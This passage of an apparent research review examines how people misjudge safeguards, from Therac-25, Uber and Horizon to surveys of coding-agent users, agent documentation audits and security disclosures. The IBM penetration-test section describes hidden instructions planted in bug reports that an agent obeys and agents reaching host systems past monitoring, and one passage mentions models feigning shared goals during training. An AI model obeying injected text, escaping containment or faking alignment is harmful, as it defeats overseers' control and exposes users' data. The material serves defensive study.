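Patients and hospital staff did complain. The first known victim immediately told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. When the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the beam could come on without the magnets that spread it, engineers took three days to answer that it could not. AECL blamed a small switch for an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, but it could not reproduce the fault and conceded to the US Food and Drug Administration that it was unsure of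 the cause. It still told hospitals that its repair had reduced the hazard "by at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Leveson and Turner suspect that AECL got this figure by multiplying the switch's failure probability by those of other interlocks. Even if that calculation was sound, it applied to a fault that probably hadn't caused the accident.

The figure had consequences at a hospital in Yakima, where a patient developed striped burns in December 1985, a little over a year before the hospital's second overdose. Staff considered chemotherapy as the cause, then her heating pad, which they X-rayed to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They also wrote to AECL, which replied with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the burns. The hospital's physicist later explained that staff had ruled out an overdose because AECL had installed additional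 safety devices, and quoted the claim of five orders of magnitude. This is unusually direct evidence that belief in a safeguard changed a judgment, although it is a recollection written after the second accident and tends to excuse the hospital. But the letter it quotes dates from September 1985, before the burns, and staff would probably not have X-rayed a heating pad if they had suspected the machine.

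The hospital staff in Yakima were therefore wrong about the effectiveness of the new devices, which existed but did not protect against the faults in the software. The staff are unlikely to have knowingly accepted a danger, since AECL had told them there was none.

AECL is harder to judge. It knew that it had left out the interlocks, but it misjudged how well software would replace them. The 1983 analysis is good evidence that this mistake was sincere, because AECL wrote it before there were any injuries to explain away. Its later reassurances are weaker evidence. The company told Yakima and Tyler that it knew of no similar accidents when it must have known at least about Hamilton. In November 1985 Canada's radiation regulator asked for an independent device to check the turntable, and a lawyer for the Hamilton clinic repeated the request in January. AECL did not add one until after the later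 accidents. By then it seems more to have been tolerating a risk that others had pointed out, although it may still have thought the risk was tiny.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's sensor data, video of the human operator and Uber's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is therefore much better documented than anything on the Therac-25.

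The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but this braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo had arranged this because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system working, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

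Uber's software had its own emergency braking, with two restrictions. When it detected a hazard that called for hard braking, it waited one second before acting and did not warn the operator during that time. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have softened the impact.

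The sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software alternately classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it discarded her previous positions each time the classification changed. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then went through its built-in one-second delay, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

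Uber relied on that operator to watch the road with hands hovering over the wheel, recognise any emergency and take over. The NTSB calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. Uber had put two people in each car until the previous autumn, but reduced this to one after a new tablet made it simpler to log events. Using one operator per car also allowed the company to run more cars.

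Uber's engineers had designed the braking delay and agreed to disable Volvo's system, so knowing acceptance explains this part of the case better than a false belief that the protection existed. Uber's later changes support this explanation. By December 2018 it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority, so both systems could run at once. The technical obstacle had been real, but when Uber had to remove it, it could do so within nine months.

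Uber did misjudge how effective the operator would be. The NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately recognised automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that seldom fails. Uber had some warning, because between April 2017 and February 2018 its in-car cameras caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Supervisors seldom checked the video unless someone had reported a problem, so managers should have wondered how many other operators were breaking the policy.

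Uber had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan; the head of operations handled safety along with everything else. Some people knew about the disabled brakes, others cut the second operator, and others seldom watched the videos. Quite possibly they never put these facts together, so nobody knew the overall risk. This is a guess, because Uber left no written estimate like AECL's fault tree to show what its managers thought the risk was before the accident.

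The operator may also have trusted too much, but probably in the driving software. That would be a misjudgment of the AI itself rather than of the protections around it. The NTSB ruled out ignorance of how the system worked as a factor in the crash.

Arizona knew less than Uber because it did not require companies testing cars with a person inside to apply for approval or describe their safety plans. The NTSB listed this weak oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash. It is hard to say whether officials wrongly believed in Uber's safeguards or never considered them.

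### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Fujitsu's Horizon system kept the accounts of British post offices. When it showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster who ran it. According to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025), a reported total of more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, which was not working properly.

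The protection here was the courts' ability to catch bad computer evidence. Anyone who wanted to use such evidence in a criminal trial in England and Wales once had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* traces this requirement to section 69 of a 1984 act. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise.

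In theory, this protects defendants well. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that a defendant needs only fairly modest evidence to challenge the presumption. If the challenge succeeds, the prosecution must prove to the usual criminal standard that the system was reliable.

To shift the burden of proof, a defendant had to show that something was wrong with Horizon. The evidence of a fault is usually inside the system, and subpostmasters had no access to the Post Office's records. Computer Weekly reported that BCS, the professional body for IT in Britain, told the government that the presumption that a computer was working correctly is "exceptionally difficult" to rebut, and that defendants in cases like Horizon struggled to obtain system logs and error reports.

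Expert witnesses might have revealed faults in the Post Office's Horizon system that subpostmasters could not see. But in 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence in its prosecutions without disclosing bugs the engineer knew about. Details of the faults became public only through a civil case brought by 555 former subpostmasters. The High Court ruled on Horizon's reliability in that case in December 2019.

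Defendants had a right to challenge the computer, but those who framed the rule overestimated how often an ordinary person could use that right. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* blames this mistake on incorrect conclusions by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. Harold Thimbleby's *Law reform driven by understanding computers* suggests why the idea appealed to people. He observes that computers are so impressive that it seems natural to assume they are reliable, and that the assumption spares courts a slow technical examination.

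Horizon is weaker evidence about what individual judges believed. A presumption determines which side has to prove what, and a judge can apply it faithfully while privately doubting the computer, so the 900 convictions cannot be counted as 900 cases of someone overestimating a safeguard.

Knowing conduct also explains much of what the Post Office did. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the government has attributed the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence properly. If that is right, some of the people who brought the cases knew that Horizon was faulty or had chosen not to find out. The presumption that computers work correctly still made concealment easier, because a prosecutor who can rely on it doesn't have to produce the records needed to prove that the system works.

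Returning to the old rule might not be enough. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which is now the subject of similar complaints. In a House of Lords debate on March 10, 2026, Lord Beamish described the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal and complained that the Post Office was opposing it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Capture dates from when section 69, which imposed a formal duty to show that the computer worked, was still in force. If the court finds the Capture convictions unsafe, that duty did not prevent them.

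The government began to reconsider the presumption in January 2025 with the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence that closed that April. In September 2026 the ministry's page still listed it as a closed call for evidence, so the ministry had probably not yet published a response. One of the ministry's concerns was that almost every prosecution now involves a phone, a camera or a database, and proving that each one worked could slow the courts considerably. The presumption was still law at the time of the Lords debate, and peers expected the government to make a narrower change through the rules of criminal procedure. One of them, Baroness Kidron, called this a "quick fix". She also asked the minister how someone accused on evidence from a faulty computer could make their case without proper access to the system,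 and said that AI systems that invent information made the presumption even harder to defend.

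## What developers and AI researchers believe, and how often they are right

Unlike accident inquiries, surveys and experiments can reach the many teams whose AI products have not yet harmed anyone. But survey researchers rarely inspect the systems themselves, so when a developer ticks "I restrict what the agent can access", the researchers usually can't tell whether it's true.

### Which safeguards developers say they have

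Much of the recent evidence concerns coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of these agents. They recruited through social media, referrals and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so there is no meaningful response rate. They received 583 submissions, including five from respondents that identified themselves as bots, and threw out 380, most because the respondent had finished implausibly fast.

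Of the 203 respondents, 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, 53% restricted what the agent could access, and 50% required an extra human review for high-risk changes. Only 20% logged or audited what the agent did, so most were not routinely checking whether the other safeguards had worked.

These answers show at most that a safeguard exists. An approval step works only if somebody reads the request. Wu and colleagues also asked how often people approved seven kinds of action without close review, and found that 64% often did so for at least one kind. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, 21% often did so, and for connecting to the internet or outside tools, 36% did. People who carefully reviewed the agent's code were only slightly less likely to often approve at least one kind of action without close review (61%, compared with 67% of the rest), and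 the difference could easily be chance.

Developers who tell a researcher that they often approve commands without close review presumably know that their approval step is weak, so their reports are better evidence that they accept the weakness than that they overestimate the step. Ignorance of the danger doesn't explain the habit either. Among the 147 people who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

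Wu and colleagues also compared the freedom people gave agents in 11 kinds of work with the safeguards they used, and found no significant association across the 110 pairings. This counts against the idea that safeguards make people bolder, because developers with more safeguards should then give their agents more freedom. But with 203 people and so many comparisons, they could have missed a modest effect, and they asked whether people used a safeguard, not how much they trusted it.

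Answers about safeguards also depend on what people mean by terms such as "restricted access". Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, fifteen asked for approval during the work, and fourteen let users write rules. But the rules are often sentences in a text file that the agent reads and is supposed to follow, which Wang and colleagues call "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". A developer who has written "never touch the production database" in such a file and one whose operating system blocks the database could both sincerely report having restricted the agent's access, and a survey would count them as equally protected.

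### Paying less attention inside a sandbox

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked more directly how people decide. They interviewed 18 software practitioners, then surveyed 115 more, recruited through industry contacts, Reddit and social media. Nobody was paid, and again there is no response rate. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, although almost half of the interviewees had claimed only partial understanding or none. Yet 63% of survey respondents also doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, so at least 41 of the 115 gave both answers.

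The illusion of explanatory depth could produce answers like these. But Salerno and colleagues did not test anyone's understanding, so some of the 73% may have been right.

Of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues compare this with a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of requests. Both figures could be true, because a careful reader would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. Salerno and colleagues also describe a better test, an experiment by a researcher named Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which exceeded what the agent was supposed to do. A human had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions that occurred. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked fewer excessive actions than either approval of each action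 or review by an AI model.

The answers about sandboxes are the most relevant to false beliefs about safeguards. 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55% said the same of safeguards that constrained risky actions. Three interviewees said they paid less attention to requests in a sandbox. By their own accounts, believing in a safeguard changed their judgment. That is sensible if the sandbox works, but Salerno and colleagues did not inspect anyone's sandbox.

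If the sandbox doesn't work, believing that it does adds to the risk, because a developer who trusts it reviews requests less carefully. The two safeguards are therefore not independent. Suppose a working sandbox stops 90% of dangerous actions, an attentive reviewer also stops 90%, and a relaxed reviewer stops 50%. With a working sandbox and a relaxed reviewer, 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of dangerous actions get through. If the sandbox turns out to be open to the internet, as in Anthropic's tests, the relaxed reviewer lets through 50%, while an attentive one would let through 10%.

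Some experienced developers seem to be more careful. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combines 13 observations of developers at work with a survey of 99. Its main conclusion is that professionals don't "vibe code", which means simply trusting the AI without reviewing what it writes. Similarly, 52% of Wu and colleagues' respondents carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code. The same people could still be lax about checking their agents' actions, because a command that deletes a folder may leave no trace in the finished code.

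### Whose job it is

Developers can also assume a safeguard is in place because it is someone else's responsibility. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI at companies, universities and open-source projects, recruited through public email addresses, contacts, referrals and paid services. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm but almost always saw preventing it as a job for someone outside their team.

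Widder and Nafus trace this largely to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. Modularity saves programmers a great deal of work because they can use a part without knowing what is inside it. It also makes it easy for them to stop thinking about what happens before or after their own part.

One interviewee had built a machine translation demo from existing models and an open-source framework. He did not take full responsibility for the framework because others had built it, and he said "the final responsibility" lay with the client who would deploy the service. Biased translations did not worry him much because he expected the next engineer to know about bias. He was in effect relying on that engineer as a safeguard, without knowing who it would be.

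Other interviewees had less trust in the companies they worked with. The technical lead of a virtual-reality company was glad that programme managers kept engineers away from customers, but he openly distrusted Facebook, whose platform his products ran on. An engineer can also say that a check is the client's job while privately suspecting that nobody will do it. The interviews are therefore good evidence that a responsibility can end up with no company taking it, but weaker evidence that people hold false beliefs about safeguards.

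*AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines developers who build products on models that others have trained. The researchers contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Seventeen (2.55%) booked an interview and 13 turned up, so the researchers added five people they knew. They also surveyed 86 practitioners on Prolific.

These developers were generally well aware of safety concerns but often did too little about them, especially when preparing a project and choosing a model. The translation engineer's imagined successor would have to notice a biased model at those stages. Poor documentation was one obstacle. People who agree to an hour-long interview about safety probably care about it more than most developers, so the typical one may well do less.

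Gao and colleagues come closest to testing what the earlier interviews found, but they did not ask a model's provider and its customer about the same safeguard. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) repeats the earlier conclusion that people take responsibility only for the parts they control, but adds no new interviews. A test would ask both companies who is supposed to filter harmful requests and count how often each names the other.

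Developers may now also pass some responsibility for security to the AI itself. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes a study of IBM's coding assistant in which users spoke of sharing authorship and responsibility with the AI, but notes that the study did not examine what happened to responsibility for security. A developer who assumes the assistant has handled security may be relying on a safeguard that doesn't exist.

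### Confidence compared with measured security

Experiments on coding assistants let researchers check developers' beliefs against the code they wrote, which the surveys can't do. For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people five short programming tasks, such as encrypting a message or adding a name to a database safely. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the internet. Two thirds of the participants were undergraduates.

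On four of the five tasks, people with the assistant wrote secure answers less often than people without it. When asked to sign a message cryptographically, 3% of those with the assistant wrote a secure answer, compared with 21% of those without it. When asked to open files only from a permitted folder, 12% of those with the assistant did so securely, compared with 29% of those without it. Yet on all five tasks, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. One participant with the assistant said during the study, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

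The experiment became a standard reference for overconfidence in AI, but it was small. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for people's backgrounds, the effect on security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Some of the striking contrasts also come from very few people. On the message-signing task, those with insecure answers gave the assistant an average trust rating of 3.53, while the 1.0 average for secure answers came from just one of the 33 participants (3%).

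Other researchers got milder results with assistants of the same era. Sandoval and colleagues ran an experiment with 58 students and found that those with AI help produced at most 10% more critical security bugs than those without it. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, treat this as a conflict with Perry's result, but note that Sandoval's tasks all involved low-level programming in C. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Perry also found no clear harm on the one task in C. In a study with 25 participants, Asare and colleagues found that AI help improved security on the more complex of their problems.

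The closest successor is an experiment by Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. They hired 44 professional developers through the website Freelancer and paid each 100 Australian dollars. The two tasks were to connect securely to a server and to let an application count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant then running OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and the other without it. The researchers told all the developers that security would be assessed.

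None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, nobody's code checked that the certificate belonged to the server it was connecting to, so an attacker could have impersonated the server. After each task, the developers rated their agreement with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". The table combines "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree"; the remaining developers were neutral.

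| Task | Copilot | Thought it was secure | Thought it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server connection | No | 17 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Server connection | Yes | 14 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Gmail access | No | 14 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| Gmail access | Yes | 17 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The rows add up to 31 confident ratings out of 44 both with and without Copilot. Fewer people recognised their code as insecure with Copilot (3, against 8), but Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on the ratings. The results therefore did not support Perry's claim that AI makes people more confident. Misplaced confidence did reappear, but it was just as common among developers working without AI.

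The connection task is a small but clear example of a missing safeguard. All 44 programs lacked the certificate check, and 31 of the developers believed the connection was secure. It is less clear whether any of them thought the check was there. Some may never have heard of it, and so didn't know it was needed. "Fully secure" is also a demanding standard, and a developer who agreed with the statement may have meant "secure enough". When the researchers later asked Copilot to review the finished code for security, it added the missing check in 42% of cases.

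Neither experiment tested agents like those of late 2026, which are far more capable than Codex or GPT-4o. Today's agents may write code that deserves more confidence, but people now see less of the work, so they have less to base their confidence on. The finding that developers are poor judges of the security of code they have just submitted is the most likely to carry over, because it did not depend on the AI.

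Interviews give a more cautious picture. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues, 2024) examines how software professionals use AI for security work. According to a summary in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), developers in the study distrusted the security of AI suggestions but rarely found problems in them. Both findings could be true, because a developer can distrust AI suggestions in general and still accept a particular one.

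Confidence can also be reasonable. *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (2025) reports that thirteen early adopters considered AI-written code secure enough for their purposes, mainly because they were not using it in real products or for anything critical. They would become overconfident only if the code later went into a real product and nobody reassessed whether it was secure enough.

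### What Field's survey of AI experts can and cannot show

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed people who study and build AI about much larger dangers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. The ERA Fellowship, a research programme in Cambridge, funded the survey, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship.

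Many of these experts did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Fifty-eight percent had never heard of scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), or had heard only the name. The same was true of 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. (Field's abstract reports that 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) Even so, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

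People who knew the concepts tended to be more worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. That is a weak relationship, in which familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

The item closest to a belief in a safeguard was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 35% agreed with it. Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest.

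The survey can't establish that experts worry less because they trust the off switch. An expert can know a term without doubting a safeguard, and worry could lead people to learn the terms, since those already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Occupation could also produce the pattern. Safety researchers know these terms because of their work, and they probably chose the work because they were worried. There were at most about ten of them, but their answers were extreme. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement with the off-switch statement was 1.29, against 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry.

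Field also ran a small experiment within the survey, which gives better evidence about cause. Participants rated their views, read one of four passages assigned at random, and rated their views again. Three passages warned about advanced technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but too little for Field to conclude that the readings had an effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the theory that experts are calm only because they haven't heard the arguments.

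Agreement with the off-switch statement also doesn't show whether a person trusts the engineering or the AI's character. One person might agree because they think companies have built reliable ways to stop an AI, and another because they think an AI would never resist. The statement covers future systems too, so nobody can check it against a real switch.

### A study that would check belief against the system

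Of these researchers, only Perry's and Mousavi's groups checked whether people's beliefs were correct. Those beliefs were about code the participants had just written in a session of about two hours, not about the protections around a working AI product. Two experiments with a total of 91 participants are weak evidence for any claim about how often engineers are wrong about their safeguards.

A better study would recruit teams that already run an AI agent and pick one safeguard from each, such as a classifier. Before anyone checked the system, the person who set up the safeguard and a colleague who relies on it would separately estimate the probability that it was on, the share of the agent's work it covered and the share of dangerous actions it would catch. They would list the gaps they already knew about, so that the researchers could tell accepted gaps from unnoticed ones. They would also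 estimate how likely the agent was to attempt something dangerous, so that the researchers could separate their view of the AI from their view of its protections. They would then rate the overall risk and say whether they would launch the product.

An outside engineer would then read the configuration and send harmless test actions that the classifier should block. If people judge well, classifiers they were 90% sure were on should be on about 90% of the time. The researchers should also count the people who thought a classifier was off when it was on, because simple confusion would produce errors in both directions. Comparing the two colleagues would test MacKenzie's certainty trough.

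With 200 teams, this would measure fairly well how common the error is. If 15% of the classifiers people thought were in place were missing, the estimate would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points.

Showing that the belief changes the risk rating would be harder. Half of the teams would learn the result before rating the risk again, and the other half would learn it right after. The second group would show how much ratings shift merely from asking twice. But only the teams with a missing classifier would have anything to correct, and 15% of 200 is 30 teams, or 15 in each group. Detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation) with the usual 80% probability takes about 64 in each group. Researchers would therefore have to audit about 850 teams, and few could get permission to inspect that many companies' systems.

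A cheaper way to cover this part is to have several hundred developers rate the risk of an agent from a written description. The copies would be identical except that the classifier would be on in half of them and off in the rest. Developers might rate an imaginary product more carefully than their own product as its launch approaches. The experiment would still show how much risk ratings depend on the safeguard, and the audit of 200 teams would show how often the safeguard is missing.

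## What document audits and security disclosures find missing from AI products

Outsiders can learn something about the safeguards in real AI products without recruiting hundreds of teams for an audit. Some researchers read what companies publish. Others try to break into the products, sometimes with permission, and report what they find. Published documents seldom show whether a safeguard works, and a break-in shows this only for the product attacked.

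### What companies publish about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (February 2026) catalogued the public documentation of 30 AI agents as it stood at the end of 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues selected the agents from 95 candidates, keeping general-purpose products that required no programming skills and had many users or a prominent developer. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five operated a web browser, and 13 were platforms businesses use to automate office work.

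Seven of the researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent, and a colleague checked every entry. They used websites, manuals, demonstrations, published papers and emails with developers, but they did not test how any agent behaved.

| What the researchers found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documents describing a sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| No documented safeguards against harmful actions | 9 |
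| No published results from the company's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by third parties | 23 |
| A safety report on the agent itself | 4 |

The last row matters because nearly all of the 30 products run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and the companies behind those models publish long safety reports about them. These reports do not cover the tools and permissions that another company has added, though a buyer can easily assume they cover the whole agent. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers and regulators risk "false assurance" from documents about the model alone.

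An undocumented safeguard may still exist. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something was absent. They found documented sandboxes for nine of the 30 agents, but some of the other 21 may have one too. How many do depends on how often companies with a sandbox mention it. If 90% of them do, about ten agents have a sandbox, including about one of the 21. If half of them do, about 18 agents have one, including about nine of the 21.

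For sandboxes, a disclosure rate of 90% seems closer to the truth than 50%, because a sandbox is a selling point and mentioning it reveals little. But test results can embarrass a company or show attackers where to look, so the lack of published results for 25 agents is much weaker evidence that nobody tested them.

Staufer and colleagues also gave every company four weeks to correct its entry. Only 23% replied, and four companies made substantive comments. Any company that had an undocumented safeguard and didn't report it missed a chance to have it listed, though the email may not have reached anyone who knew about the safeguard.

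The Index found information on all eight of its safety items only for Claude Code, and on just one item each for Manus and Moonshot AI's agent. It did not survey buyers about what they believed, so it is evidence of how much a buyer would have to assume or ask about, but not of how often buyers assume wrongly.

### Platforms that leave safeguards to the customer

The business platforms had the least safety information, with 66% of the items blank, compared with 44% for chat applications. This is partly because the customer builds the final agent. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer safeguards as optional modules and publish little about any built-in protections. Seven of the 13 business platforms described ways for customers to set up safeguards but no sandbox or other containment.

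HubSpot's Breeze shows how this division of work can mislead a careful buyer. Customers create an agent by filling in a template. Its actions require human approval by default, but an agent triggered automatically, such as by a change to a customer record, can run in the background without approval. An employee who saw the approval screen while building the agent might reasonably think that a person approves everything it does. HubSpot also restricts agents through tool permissions and user roles, and mostly confines them to a company's internal databases, which limits the damage they could do elsewhere.

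HubSpot also has certifications such as SOC 2, for which an outside auditor examines how a company protects the data it holds. The certificate is evidence about passwords, backups and access to data, but it doesn't show that the customer's own agent will refuse a harmful instruction, because the auditor never saw that agent.

Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product that neither company fully controls. The platform doesn't know what the customer will connect the agent to, and the customer can't inspect the model. Each can then assume that the other has dealt with a danger, like the translation engineer who left biased output to whoever came next.

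*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, published in May 2026, describes tests that Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research ran on two proprietary agent products in 2025. (In a penetration test, a company lets testers try to break into its system.) One product was a platform for designing agents. Its developers had imposed few security restrictions because they regarded it as a place to experiment and expected users to add safeguards before putting an agent to real use. But users could publish an agent to a public address directly from the platform without having to add any safeguards.

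The testers got from the platform's tools into the system that hosted the platform. They found weak isolation, no limits on outgoing connections, and data left over from earlier sessions that another user might have been able to read. Customers could not have fixed most of this, because the provider owned the hosting system.

### What the developers thought protected them

The other product that Eykholt and colleagues tested was an assistant that reads software bug reports and proposes fixes. The testers again reached the hosting system, and from there they could reach copies of other customers' code. Afterwards they asked the developers what had been protecting the product, so this is one of the few cases with evidence of both the protections a team believed it had and those it actually had.

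The developers named user approval as one protection. The assistant started work only when a user put a special tag on a bug report, and in the team's view that user was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The testers showed that an outsider could hide instructions in a report that the assistant would read but the approving user would not see. The developers had also restricted the assistant to a list of commands, but some of those commands could do more than the team realised.

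They also relied on the company's existing cloud systems, which had hosted other applications and already had logging and monitoring. The monitoring missed the attack because the assistant's commands came from a trusted internal service rather than an unfamiliar address. The cloud systems' record with ordinary applications, like the Therac-20's clean record, came from conditions that no longer applied.

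All of these safeguards existed, but the team was wrong about how well they worked against an agent. The error was partly about the AI. The developers seem to have known what their cloud monitoring did, but they did not realize that an agent that writes and runs its own commands would behave more like an employee taking orders from strangers than an ordinary application.

The developers gave these answers after the testers had broken in, so they had a reason to present their precautions favorably. The remark about consent may also be more about blame than about the likelihood of an attack. Eykholt and colleagues do not report any risk rating from before the tests, so it is unclear whether the team would have acted differently had it known the truth. Two products are too few to show how common such mistakes are, but they do count against the hope that strict internal review prevents them,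 because both had gone through a more formal process than most open-source agents do.

### Safeguards in the research literature

Published research on agents gives safeguards little attention too, even where the agents do dangerous work. In August 2026, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers about agents that carry out security tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software or testing a network by attacking it. Only 13% of the papers described a separate layer of safeguards, and 13% described a point at which a human reviews the work. In 15%, another agent acted as a critic. Fully autonomous operation appeared in 95%. (The categories overlap, since 95% and 13% add up to more than 100%.)

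Nie and colleagues conclude that the field has not yet built agents "whose authority is bounded or whose behavior is auditable". But these are research systems, and many ran in closed test environments where a missing approval step could do little harm. A researcher may also leave a safeguard out of a paper because it does not affect the results. The percentages matter more if a company builds a product from one of these designs, because its engineers could assume the published design was complete.

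Research also gives some reason to doubt that a company's planned safeguards would fail independently. Dung and Mai examined which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven techniques for making AI models behave well. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. The same five conditions could defeat all three. These include a model pretending during training to share its developers' goals, and tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

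Some of the other techniques complement each other. In AI debate, two models argue in front of a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, so it doesn't depend on anyone judging the model's answers. In Dung and Mai's analysis, only one of the seven conditions, a model generalising dangerously from its safety training, would defeat both techniques. But they knew of no leading model trained with debate, so the combination is still a proposal.

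Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by argument, not by testing models, and they call them tentative. They left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they consider promising additions because these methods work so differently. Their analysis is therefore about how developers train a model, and it doesn't show that the sandbox, the classifier and the monitoring around the model would fail together.

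The press coverage was less careful. Foom, a science journalism site, reported that the safety methods companies are known to apply all tend to fail simultaneously in certain foreseeable situations, and contrasted this with documents in which Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI promise defence in depth. The article didn't mention that the analysis set monitoring aside, so someone who knew only the article would probably underrate those companies' protections. The companies' promises alone might lead someone to imagine layers that fail independently, but Dung and Mai found little reason to expect that of the training techniques.

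### A database without a password and a forgotten account

Security disclosures cover less than these reviews, but they give much firmer evidence of what was missing. In January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz examined the public-facing systems of DeepSeek, a newly famous Chinese AI developer. Within minutes its researchers found a database that anyone on the internet could open and control without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems.

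DeepSeek left stored chats in a database that the public could open without a login. A competent buyer would have assumed a login was required and probably would not have thought to ask. The oldest entries dated from January 6, and Wiz announced its discovery on January 29, according to Fortune (2025). These dates suggest an exposure of about three weeks, though they don't show when the database became public. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz reported it. The case is good evidence that a safeguard was missing, but these accounts don't indicate what DeepSeek's engineers believed, so it is poor evidence of a mistaken belief inside the company.

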